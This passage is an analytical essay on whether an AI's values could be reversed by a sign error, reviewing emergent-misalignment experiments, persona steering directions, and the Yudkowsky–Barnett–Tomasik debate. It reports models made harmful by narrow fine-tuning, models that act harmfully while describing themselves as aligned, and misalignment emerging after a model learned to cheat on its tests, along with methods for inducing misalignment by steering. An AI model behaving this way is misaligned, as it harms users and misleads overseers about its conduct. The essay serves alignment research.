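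The experiments support one part of the conjecture, that models have opposed characters available and that modest training or a single cue can bring one out. The Terminator result fits especially well, since the training was all on good conduct. Another part is that training for good behaviour makes the bad character easier to reach than before. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment doesn't test this, because it trained the model on bad behaviour. The Terminator result is a special case, because the films linked the good machine to the bad one before fine-tuning began. A direct test would train models on many good properties that aren't associated with famous villains, and measure how easily people could elicit the opposite properties before and after training.

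Models also seem able to recover from the bad character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an emergently misaligned model on secure code, and its behaviour improved. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave 108 deliberately misaligned models further training to make their answers agree with one another. The training generally weakened malice, although it made flattery worse. If malice were the settled character of an emergently misaligned model, one might expect the training to strengthen it. Africa and Mani suspect that the main cause is how the methods generate their training answers, so the result is only a hint about which character was dominant.

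### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

If fine-tuning gave a model a complete villainous persona, the model should identify itself as misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six narrow datasets. They asked each model 350 questions, ten times each, and measured how often at least one of the ten answers was harmful. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned AI and a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled.

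| Fine-tuning data | Worst of ten answers was harmful | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medicine | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row "coherent-persona" and the rest "inverted-persona". Inverted-persona models behave harmfully but describe themselves as aligned. The name doesn't mean that their values were inverted.

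The models differed in the same way when the researchers showed each one its own answer next to a substitute and asked which it would be more likely to write. The risky-finance model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The insecure-code model picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time and its own very harmful ones only 14% of the time.

A simpler explanation for these denials than deception is that fine-tuning altered the habits behind harmful answers and left most of the habits behind self-description alone. A deceptive model would presumably try to hide its conduct too, but the security model gave harmful answers as readily as any of the six. On another set of questions, the inverted-persona models rated themselves somewhat more misaligned than the original did, at 0.28 to 0.41 against 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks more like a partial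 change than a lie.

Every model also gave harmful answers less often in a single run than in the worst of ten, so the same question sometimes got a harmful answer and sometimes a harmless one. The results come mainly from one base model, though a smaller test on Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar split.

### Damage to the whole cast

Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning can also damage a model's general ability to portray characters, which they call persona-model collapse. To look for it, they had four models each play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. Each character answered a 30-item morality questionnaire ten times, rating statements from 0 to 5.

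Fine-tuning on insecure code made the answers more extreme and less repeatable. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and 73% afterwards. Repeatability, which Costa and Vicente measure by how little a character's rating of the same item varies, fell by 75% on average. In GPT-4o, repeated ratings by one character differed by four or five points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and item, up from none before fine-tuning.

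Training on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings, to 48%, and cut repeatability across the four models by 60% on average. Harmless data therefore caused some of the disturbance, and harmful data added to it. Most unstable ratings moved by a single point after training on secure code, but after insecure code a character more often gave a substantially different answer.

Costa and Vicente also gave the questionnaire to the original models after telling them to play toxic characters, and the models' ratings for caring about others and for fairness fell. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated both highly, and most of them rated nearly every moral concern highly. A model with negated human values, if it answered frankly, should have rated care and fairness near the bottom.

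Whether the models stayed competent depends on the test. None of the four showed a detectable loss on a broad exam of factual knowledge. But GPT-4o also scored the open answers for coherence, on a scale of 0 to 100. The insecure version of GPT-4o got 95.8, while the insecure version of Qwen3.5 got 42.5, down from 96.7. GPT-4o therefore comes much closer to satisfying the second premise than Qwen3.5 does.

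### Villains and minimisers

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models gave the most harmful answers to test questions nearest the fine-tuning data and the least harmful answers to the most distant ones. The study used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each of 822 questions lay from the data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. A minimiser of human values would instead be equally harmful on every subject, apart from differences in how much harm it could do.

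Li and colleagues then told the original models to act evil, without any fine-tuning. On a broader set of questions, the average correlation for four models was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the same four after training on insecure code. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. The contrast is less clear than the averages suggest, because the prompted models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The fine-tuned models were more consistent, all at −0.64 or below.

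The format of the fine-tuning data also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment on the standard questions fell by about half on average. A reversed utility function would stay reversed whether or not later questions looked like the examples that reversed it.

The classical argument overstates how difficult it is to reverse these models' character. A few thousand bad examples can be enough, without anyone flipping a sign, and a company could plausibly collect that many by accident. Models can also generate their own bad examples, since researchers have found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning in which a model learned to cheat on its tests.

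The result also doesn't establish a sign flip, which would require the model to contain V and something to reverse all of it. So far, the models that fine-tuning has turned bad act like stereotypical villains, but only inconsistently. Such a model threatens people when someone asks about ruling the world, then answers the next question normally. That is bad in a product with millions of users, but it doesn't involve a search for the worst outcome.

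Nearly all of the evidence comes from short answers to single questions, which give a model little opportunity to pursue goals. A villain's role can include goals and plans, and a model that played the role consistently through long tasks might do much more harm than these tests show.

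## Whether values lie along directions that can be reversed

Fine-tuning can make a chatbot's character bad, but this doesn't show whether the finished model contains anything whose sign an error could flip. Researchers can check this directly, because they can read and change the numbers that make up a model's internal activity while it runs. Many traits correspond, at least roughly, to directions, which are patterns in this activity that researchers can add or subtract. If good conduct as a whole lay along one direction and the model's skill lay elsewhere, a trained network would come close to satisfying the first two premises of the sign-flip argument.

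### How researchers find a direction

A language model processes each token in layers. Each layer reads a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. In Qwen2.5-14B, the list has 5,120 numbers.

To find the direction for a trait such as recklessness, researchers usually take these steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in the trait, such as a reckless and a cautious answer to the same question.
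2. Run the model on all of them and record the residual stream at one layer.
3. Average the recordings for the reckless texts, then do the same for the cautious ones.
4. Subtract the cautious average from the reckless one.

If the list had only two numbers, subtracting an average of (1, 1) from an average of (3, 1) would give the direction (2, 0). The second number, which might represent the subject of the text, would cancel out.

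The pairs should differ only in the trait, or the direction will pick up other differences too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) addresses this by keeping the text identical. The model processed each response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as cautious. Any difference in activity over the response then comes from the model's representation of the speaker.

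### Adding, subtracting, removing and reversing

Let h be the model's activity, v a direction of length 1, and c the distance that h extends along v. The table shows what four operations do to c for three inputs.

| Operation | New activity | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | 3 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Add | h + 2v | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Subtract | h − 2v | 1 | −1.5 | −4 |
| Remove | h − cv | 0 | 0 | 0 |
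| Reverse | h − 2cv | −3 | −0.5 | 2 |

Steering adds a fixed amount to c or subtracts one from it. Suppose c represents the model's rating of a plan, and the model rates three plans. Subtracting a fixed amount lowers all three ratings but leaves the first plan ranked above the third. Removing c makes the ratings equal. Only reversing the sign of c ranks the third plan above the first, as negating a utility function does.

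Removing a trait differs from reversing it. For example, researchers have found that removing a single direction stops many chatbots from refusing requests. Such a chatbot helps with harmful requests when someone makes them, but it doesn't look for ways to cause harm.

A true reversal may also produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. If c is normally around 5, reversing it gives −5, and the later layers may not have learned to process such values. Most experiments add, subtract or remove a direction instead. These experiments can show that a trait depends on a direction, but they are weaker evidence that the model ranks outcomes along it.

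### Subtracting a change in the weights

Directions also exist among a model's weights. In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. A task vector is the difference between the weights after and before fine-tuning:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)

Adding τ to the starting weights gives the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it gives the negated model, whose weights are 2θ(start) − θ(fine-tuned). If fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, negation sets it to 0.47.

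Ilharco and colleagues found that negating a task vector made a model worse at that task while changing its performance on other tasks little. Negating the vector for toxic writing made a language model write less toxic text. This was useful for removing behaviour, but getting worse at a task is usually a loss of skill rather than a reversal of it. A model that had lost the skill of reading handwritten digits would score around 10% by guessing. A model that had reversed the skill would score close to 0%, because it would have to recognise each digit in order to avoid naming it.

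The formula has the same form as the reversed model ρ²/π from the mathematics of reward, because the logarithm of ρ²/π is 2 log ρ − log π. Both reverse only what tuning changed. But a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the two reversals may give different results.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of weight changes don't simply add up. Nadaf trained four versions of Qwen2.5-14B on bad examples from different fields and added their weight changes together. The combined model shifted towards misaligned answers less than three of the four individual models did. Nadaf also subtracted the part of the weight change associated with a reckless persona from three published misaligned models, but this did not make them behave better. The subtracted part made up only 0.3% of the total change.

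Another edit stopped the layers from writing along the persona direction. When Nadaf steered the edited model, misalignment returned at the same strength as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the direction had formed again inside the space the edit had cleared. These edits all translated activity into weights in the same way, so another method might work better. But the results suggest that a direction that is easy to find in a model's activity may have no simple counterpart in its weights, where a memory error or a faulty edit would occur.

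### A feature for a toxic persona

The strongest evidence for a shared direction comes from steering. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers looked for what changes inside GPT-4o when training on narrow bad examples makes it broadly misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activity as a sum of a few features. The features come from a set of 2.1 million, each with its own direction.

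The researchers used 44 questions to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. From the features that had become more active, they took the 1,000 of most interest and steered the model with each one. They kept the ten that affected misalignment most while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

Adding the strongest feature, named "toxic persona", to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed such answers. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one.

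This looks a lot like a quantity with a sign, but the texts that activate the feature most are quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it produces answers in the style of a comically evil character. The feature also controls only some kinds of bad behaviour. Adding it led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Reversing a single ranking of outcomes should have affected both illegal recommendations and factual errors.

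In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on four open models. They chose about 30 features per model and steered with each, again allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. A fifth of the features caused misalignment.

| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
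| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

The 62% is well above the 35% from fine-tuning the same model on bad examples. It comes from eight questions with 30 answers each, and the steered model sometimes added that its cruel plans were hypothetical. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with features drawn at random from those that fine-tuning had changed most. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the random features produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2 to 5% for the chosen features. The effect is therefore specific to certain features, though most of the chosen ones had only weak effects.

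Steering could also reduce misalignment in fine-tuned models. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature, associated with megalomaniac declarations, lowered it to about 1%. But the features that caused the most misalignment were not always the best at suppressing it, and the strongest ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to suppress it across subjects. If all these features measured a single quantity, a feature that strongly raised it when added should also have strongly lowered it when subtracted.

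Adding features linked to good behaviour could also suppress misalignment. In Llama, adding a feature for statements about being an assistant cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% after training on bad medical advice. Weakening a villain feature and strengthening an assistant feature are different operations, although both lead to ordinary behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for texts that activate these features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and control, and a good deal of irony and mockery. The documents came from a similar open collection because the companies behind the four models haven't published their training data. Even if a text activates a feature, that doesn't prove the text helped to create it.

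Fine-tuning on the documents themselves caused little misalignment. Even after a language model had tidied them and given each a matching question, at most 4.6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, in a run where nearly a third of all answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material led to up to 10.4% misaligned answers, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character learned in pretraining to the role of assistant. If so, the feature represents one of many characters rather than the assistant's own values reversed.

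### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

Vetter et al. and the OpenAI researchers chose their features by examining models that fine-tuning had already made misaligned. Nadaf found the persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such fine-tuning, and saved them to disk before testing their effect.

For each of four subjects, including code and sports, Nadaf took the four directions that best captured the difference between reckless and cautious speakers, which together define a persona subspace. The overlap between subjects' persona subspaces averaged 0.51, where 1 means that two subspaces coincide, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The directions for writing style overlapped even more across subjects, but about 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the style subspace.

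Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad examples, with and without these directions, and also added them to the original model.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove throughout fine-tuning | Fell from 27.7% to 0% | 27.5% |
| Remove only after fine-tuning | Fell by about a third | No reduction |
| Add to the original model | Rose from 0% to 45.4% | No misaligned answers |

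At least 98% of the answers in the last row were coherent. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on bad examples uses a structure that already exists in the model and applies to several subjects. It supports a weak form of the first premise, in which one small part of a model's activity broadly influences its behavior.

The second row weakens the case for a single control, because removing the directions after the model had become misaligned left about two thirds of the misalignment. Either the misaligned behavior also depended on other parts of the network, or removing the directions is less effective at that stage.

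Misalignment may also not be separable from a model's other abilities. Removing the directions during fine-tuning stopped the model from learning even the narrow bad advice in its training examples, and its success at that task fell from 90% to 0%. In another run, Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights that misaligned models share. This slightly reduced the model's general tendency towards misaligned answers, but it also cut its ability to portray a competent bad character on request from 9.3 to 3.5, measured by how strongly it preferred suitable answers. The same restriction on random weight directions left that ability at 9.6. In this model, being bad and knowing how a bad person would talk therefore appear to depend on some of the same mechanisms.

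Nadaf did not test the general ability of the model that stayed well behaved, and notes that the intervention may have damaged its capacity to represent characters at all. The directions also come from a model already trained as an assistant, so it is unclear whether pretraining alone created them.

### Pushing a model away from the bad persona

Subtracting the persona direction can make a model more misaligned, which suggests that the direction is not simply a scale running from evil to good. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed the direction from a Qwen2.5 model that had learned to give openly harmful advice, and its misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. But subtracting the direction while training a Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice raised misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50%. The increase appeared in three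 separate training runs, and subtracting random directions did not cause it.

Nadaf summarises their explanation as compensation. Subtraction pushes the model below its usual position on the direction, and training pushes it upward so that it can still fit the bad examples. Presumably, this upward push remains when the subtraction stops.

The opposite procedure can protect a model. Drake and Eberstadt describe a defence by Runjin Chen and colleagues, who add a bad trait's direction during fine-tuning so that training no longer has to move the model that way to fit the examples. A sign error might therefore cause the damage that the defence is meant to prevent, although the two results come from different set-ups. This is a realistic way for a wrong sign to matter, but it would produce a worse persona after a training run rather than a model that instantly starts minimising human values.

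Drake and Eberstadt also saw a model move backwards along the direction without being steered that way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. Low-rank fine-tuning, which limits how the weights can change, moved the model towards the bad persona and produced 3.4% misaligned answers. Full fine-tuning on the same data moved it slightly away and produced 0.3%. The eight test questions can't show whether the second model was unusually good or just normal, but it did nothing strange, so moving away from the bad persona seems to lead mostly to ordinary behaviour.

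They also took the direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. So part of the direction carries over between related models, but the effect was small.

### The same direction in another context

A single sign flip would have to reverse a model's behavior in every context, from medical advice to military planning. Flipping a fixed direction can do that only if the direction represents much the same thing in all of those contexts.

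Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this with 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four open models. They measured how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability, P, that it gives to words associated with it. For a small push along a direction,

change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output overall. Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the probability of the concept's words. It is 0.3 when P is 10% and only about 0.03 when P is 0.1%, so the same push has roughly a tenth of the effect on a concept that hardly fits the context. Alignment here means the correlation between the words that the push favours and the words that belong to the concept. It runs from −1 to 1, and its sign determines whether the push raises or lowers the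 concept's probability.

Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for each concept in several contexts, then tested each direction in the other contexts. A transferred direction kept only about 10 to 40% of the alignment that the new context's own best direction had, and the figures were lowest in the early layers. When they applied one averaged direction per concept to 16,000 web passages, the effect depended on alignment, capacity and responsiveness. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Where alignment was low, adding a concept's own direction could suppress the concept.

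If values behave like these concepts, reversing one fixed direction would make a model worse in some contexts, leave it unchanged in many, and perhaps improve it in a few. The result would be quite different from −V, which ranks outcomes the same way in every context.

The experiment also found that, while the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the model's top 2.5%. Steering, like training with a KL penalty, is therefore mostly limited to selecting among tokens the model was already fairly likely to write. Over a long answer, however, small pushes can add up, because each selected token changes what is likely next.

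None of the 50 concepts was chosen as a test of moral values, and the results concern individual words. A broad trait may have a steadier direction than a colour or a place. The persona experiments suggest this, since one direction changed answers to very different questions, though the effect was uneven. Shafran and Geva's result makes it less likely that a direction found with a few dozen questions controls everything a model does.

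### Separate values and the links between them

Human values might also occupy several directions. In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the ten values in Schwartz's theory, which Nie and colleagues also tried to reverse by fine-tuning. For each value, they trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's activity whether a text expressed that value. The classifier's weights give a direction. The researchers kept only classifiers that were more than 95% accurate on new examples.

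The model therefore had a usable direction for each value, but the directions weren't independent. Steering Llama-3-8B towards achievement with an earlier method also made it express the values of power and stimulation more. Yang and colleagues call this value leakage. They reduced it by changing only the neurons that most promoted or suppressed a value, and the remaining leakage mainly affected related values.

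They also ran one of the few tests of general competence under steering, using a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU. Averaged over the ten values, Llama-3-8B scored between 64.1% and 65.0% under three steering methods, compared with 65.7% normally. One method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 72.6% to 65.7%, but the other two had almost no effect. A model can therefore keep most of its knowledge when someone changes the values it expresses, which supports half of the second premise. However, the exam doesn't test whether the model could pursue the new values skilfully, and these experiments strengthened values rather than reversing them.

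In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) calculated directions for the 19 values in a later version of Schwartz's theory, using pairs of advice answers in which only one strongly expressed the value. They steered with at most two directions at a time, because using more tended to dilute each value and risked making the answers less coherent. Values concerned with the person's own success and status were the hardest to steer.

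Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Concern for other people lies opposite personal power and achievement. If a language model's directions had this structure, pushing the model away from concern for others would make it more ambitious and self-interested. An ambitious person may do a lot of harm, but doesn't usually want other people's suffering for its own sake.

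Honesty also seems to be partly separate from other good behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The paper then steered the fine-tuned model towards honesty with a direction taken from the original model. Depending on the steering method, the honesty score rose to 74.6% or 79.4%, but 20.8% or 24.2% of the answers were still misaligned. If both measures had tracked one underlying quantity, steering that raised honesty well above its original level should also have removed the misalignment.

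### Traits that return by another route

If a trait depended on a single direction, blocking that direction would prevent the trait for good. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on bad advice while penalising changes in a small set of features. They first checked that each feature could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty was

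max(0, current activity − original activity)²

so it applied only when training pushed the feature in the bad direction. On average over six kinds of bad examples, this cut broad misalignment by 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the model became about 4% worse at giving the narrow bad advice it was supposed to learn.

With longer training, however, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other features or layers for the same purpose. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they penalised a trait's direction during training, because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf's complete removal of the persona subspace held for a second pass through the data, but it also stopped the model from learning its narrow task.

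This redundancy makes a simple accidental reversal less plausible, because if a model can build the same trait in several places, an error in one is likely to leave the others working. Redundancy is less reassuring if the reversal comes from training, which can change all those places at once.

### A test for a reversible objective

A decisive test of separability would need a long task in which doing badly takes as much skill as doing well. Suppose a model manages a simulated river and normally tries to keep it clean, while other players push the pollution back towards its usual level. Researchers would find the direction that seems to represent the model's goal, reverse it, and let the model act for hundreds of steps in rivers they hadn't used to find the direction. They would also give the model exams and ask it to predict how various actions would affect the river.

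| What the reversed model does | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Pollutes the river about as effectively as it used to clean it, with exams and predictions unchanged | A reversible objective |
| Predicts well but leaves the river near its usual level | The goal has gone and nothing has replaced it |
| Talks about poisoning the river but makes little progress | A villainous persona without effective pursuit |
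| Fails the exams and acts at random | General damage |

Neither random directions of the same size nor removing the direction should produce the first result. The model should also plan for its new goal, for example by cooperating with the other players until it controls the pumps. A model that passed in many unrelated tasks after the same small change would satisfy the first two premises.

None of the steering studies above ran this test. They measured the probabilities of words, multiple-choice answers or short replies. The text-based games that Nie and colleagues used come closer, because they require a series of actions. But the team had retrained its models to value achievement less, and a lower score doesn't show that a model was trying to lose.

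## Whether learned values bring the worst outcomes within reach

The third premise is that the reversed quantity must accurately represent which outcomes are worse than death. Designers who write a utility function by hand can leave those outcomes out. Developers of language models have much less choice, because a model learns about kindness and cruelty from the same text.

### One label for everything bad

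Yudkowsky points out that a system able to identify all of V can also identify its minimum. This matters even without a sign error. If an AI cares about V, the most effective threat against it is to bring about V's minimum, so an extortionist has a reason to prepare that outcome.

He allows a possible exception for an AI that learns from labelled examples, if the labellers give the same "bad" label to death and to everything worse. Suppose they label a flourishing future 1, the present state of the world 0, and extinction, paperclips and mass torment all −1. Negating the labels gives the last three the top score of 1. The reversed agent would presumably choose the easiest of them, and killing people is easier than keeping vast numbers alive in torment.

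Yudkowsky warns that simple errors might still lead such a system to V, though he doesn't describe how. One possible route is through a network trained to recognise bad outcomes. Such a network usually outputs the probability that an outcome is bad, which can be higher for some bad outcomes than for others. Suppose it gives 98% for a painless extinction and 99.9% for mass torture, because torture more closely resembles the other bad examples in its training data. An agent that maximises this probability will choose torture, although the labellers never ranked the two.

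The exception doesn't apply to language models, because they learn about terrible outcomes before fine-tuning begins. Their pretraining text includes prisoners' memoirs, medical case reports, horror fiction and arguments about whether some lives are worse than death. A model that predicts this text well has learned, at least roughly, which fates people dread most, and coarse labels in fine-tuning don't erase that knowledge. Developers could filter the text, but a thorough filter would remove a good deal of history, medicine and law.

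### Knowing about values and being moved by them

The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. A doctor who treats pain and a torturer may know much the same about pain. In the expected-utility formula, knowledge of what people dread informs the probabilities, and only the utilities determine what the agent wants. A paperclip maximiser could predict exactly how much people would hate its plans, but negating its utility function wouldn't make that knowledge matter more to its choices. Tomasik makes the same distinction in his near-miss essay on the Reducing Suffering website, where he says that an AGI would surely come to understand what people had intended but might not care.

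The persona findings weaken this reply. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code made it talk like a villain, although the examples contained no such talk. The model had already learned how villains talk in pretraining, and the fine-tuning made it act on that knowledge. In Nadaf's experiments, misbehaving and portraying a bad character also seemed to depend partly on the same mechanisms. Knowledge of cruelty is therefore more likely to affect behavior in a language model than in an agent that keeps its beliefs separate from its utilities.

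But the models used their knowledge of characters. A villain in a story usually wants power, money or revenge, none of which requires ranking all possible futures by how much people dread them. A persona devoted to causing the worst possible outcome would need that ranking, and a model portraying such a persona could draw on everything it had read about suffering. The fine-tuned models haven't behaved like this persona. Most of those trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly when they answered a morality questionnaire as themselves.

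### The dispute over Barnett's claim

The difference between knowing and caring is also central to a dispute about how hard it is to specify human values. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had long written about the "value identification problem", the task of telling an advanced agent which outcomes are valuable. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be further from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. A safe wish would have to mention her life, her health and many other things.

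In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made the problem of specifying human values look easier than MIRI had suggested. When asked which outcomes are good, GPT-4 gave answers about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Barnett thought this went beyond understanding human values, since an AI that merely understood them might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 stated its judgements in a form that people could check. He expected developers would soon be able to ask a successor about any outcome and use its replies as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about maximising that function.

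Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting values into an AI's preferences, and that this is harder because human values are complex and there is more to get right. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build it but are no reason to expect that anyone can.

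Another defender of this view argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about economics will probably fail at other subjects too, whereas one that doesn't value human welfare may still be excellent at astrophysics. A critic answered that training can penalise bad conduct just as it penalises false statements. That is true of conduct that developers can observe and score, but it doesn't settle what a model would pursue in situations that training never covered.

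Barnett also quotes a concession from MIRI's Rob Bensinger that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to reach GPT-4's level of language ability so early. Much of the rest of the argument is about who said what in the 2000s and 2010s, which is irrelevant to sign flips. Sign flips depend heavily on what developers do with a value function that a program can call.

One participant summed up Barnett's position as code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. An agent built to maximise the answer would satisfy the first premise by construction, and its code would have an obvious place where a stray minus sign could reverse the goal. The progress Barnett sees in specifying values would then bring back the classical sign-flip problem. Yudkowsky worries that a model can predict values without having them, but that gap also gives some protection against a flip if developers never connect the model's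 judgements to an optimiser in this way.

Barnett counts a value function as adequate if it judges about as well as a human. A reversed agent with such a function would prefer torment to extinction, because most people can rank those two. But the function might not be accurate enough for the agent to find anything close to the true minimum, because an agent that searched hard for the lowest-rated outcome would soon be using it to rate descriptions unlike any that people had judged.

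A year later, Barnett restated his main point, that theorists around 2015 had imagined an AI pursuing a flawed goal to its literal extreme, while current models usually follow instructions as the user meant them. This ability helps with sign errors in ordinary language. For example, a model reading the aide's email to the Clinton campaign, which calls a phishing message "legitimate" and then urges a password change, could well ask whether he meant "illegitimate". But the ability doesn't help with a sign error in the training code, because that error changes the model that interprets the instructions.

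### One wrong term or many small errors

A hand-written utility function and a learned one can be slightly wrong in different ways. Suppose someone codes human values as a sum:

V = happiness + freedom + variety − suffering

If the programmer leaves out a term, the agent neglects one thing that people care about. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent that doesn't account for boredom might have everyone relive a single excellent experience forever, which would waste most of the future without tormenting anybody.

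If the programmer instead reverses the last sign, the agent values suffering as well as happiness. If its resources are fixed and its utility is a simple sum of the terms, it will put everything into whichever term increases most per unit of resources. If that term is suffering, the result is nearly as bad as under −V, even though three of the four terms are correct.

A learned value is more likely to be wrong in many small ways. Tomasik suggests "human values plus some random noise" as a crude model of a near-miss AI. Suppose the learned score is V + e, where V is an outcome's true value, e is an error unrelated to V, and both are normally distributed. If the errors have half the standard deviation of V, then V accounts for 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the variation in the score. Outcomes that score 5 points above average then have a true value 4 points above average, on average. An AI that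 seeks high scores would therefore still favor better outcomes, though they would be less good than their scores indicate, whereas an AI with a reversed term would favor outcomes that are worse on that term.

Reversing this score produces an outcome 4 points worse than average instead of 5, so small unrelated errors offer little protection. Errors matter more if they grow faster than V among extreme outcomes. The highest and lowest scores then mostly reflect error, and an agent that searches hard in either direction finds outcomes that people would consider neither wonderful nor terrible.

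Errors can also share a cause, as in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds example, where the AI repeats one mistake in every mind it creates. A learned value could produce this kind of near-miss without a sign flip.

### Tomasik's argument without a formula

Tomasik's case for worrying about near-misses has several steps, and some of them depend on how the AI stores its values.

| Step | Does it assume coded values? |
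|---|---|
| Moving an AI towards human values makes an almost-right result more likely | No |
| Almost-right AIs may create many minds of the kind people sympathise with | No |
| One small error can reverse all the values together | Yes, or learned values that are equally separable |
| The more precisely people specify a value, the worse its reversal | Yes, because it depends on the previous step |
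| Without alignment work, near-miss risk is roughly zero | It assumes that only alignment work brings human values into the AI |

The first two steps apply even to people. Tomasik describes a Buddhist tradition of freeing doomed animals that has become a business. Customers buy captive birds to release them, and hunters trap birds to meet the demand. After the release, they often trap the same birds again. The trade wouldn't exist if nobody cared about animals, yet no one wrote that value down as a formula or got a sign wrong. The damage stays fairly small because it grows only with the number of customers, and Tomasik presumes that human concern for animals prevents more suffering than it causes.

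From the fourth step, Tomasik concludes that in a sign-flip scenario, persuading people that insects matter makes things worse for insects, because the reversed AI will then add tormented ants and cockroaches to its plans. He points out that the size of this risk depends on the value. Happiness, like paperclips, is rare compared with what an AI could produce, so an AI that eliminated it would remove little, whereas one that maximised suffering could add an enormous amount. He remarks, half joking, that this may be the only good argument for caring about happiness alone.

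A language model trained on more writing about insects learns more about what might harm them. That knowledge becomes dangerous in the way Tomasik describes only if something reverses the model's concern for insects along with everything else it values. The steering experiments found that traits are spread over several directions, with effects that vary by context, so such a complete reversal is hard to produce by accident.

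The last step fails for language models in the opposite direction. A company that did no alignment work would still pretrain its model on human writing, and the model could portray both saintly and sadistic characters. Near-miss risk would therefore be above zero even before anyone tried to align the model.

### The bottom of a reward model's scale

A reward model is the closest thing to a learned V. If it gave its lowest scores to what people dread most, the third premise would hold for any training run that used it.

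Reward models learn from comparisons in which only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt would change none of their predictions. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* therefore warns that large negative rewards "don't have objective meaning". The same answer would still come last after such a shift, but no score stands for "as bad as death", so an answer with a very low score need not be terrible.

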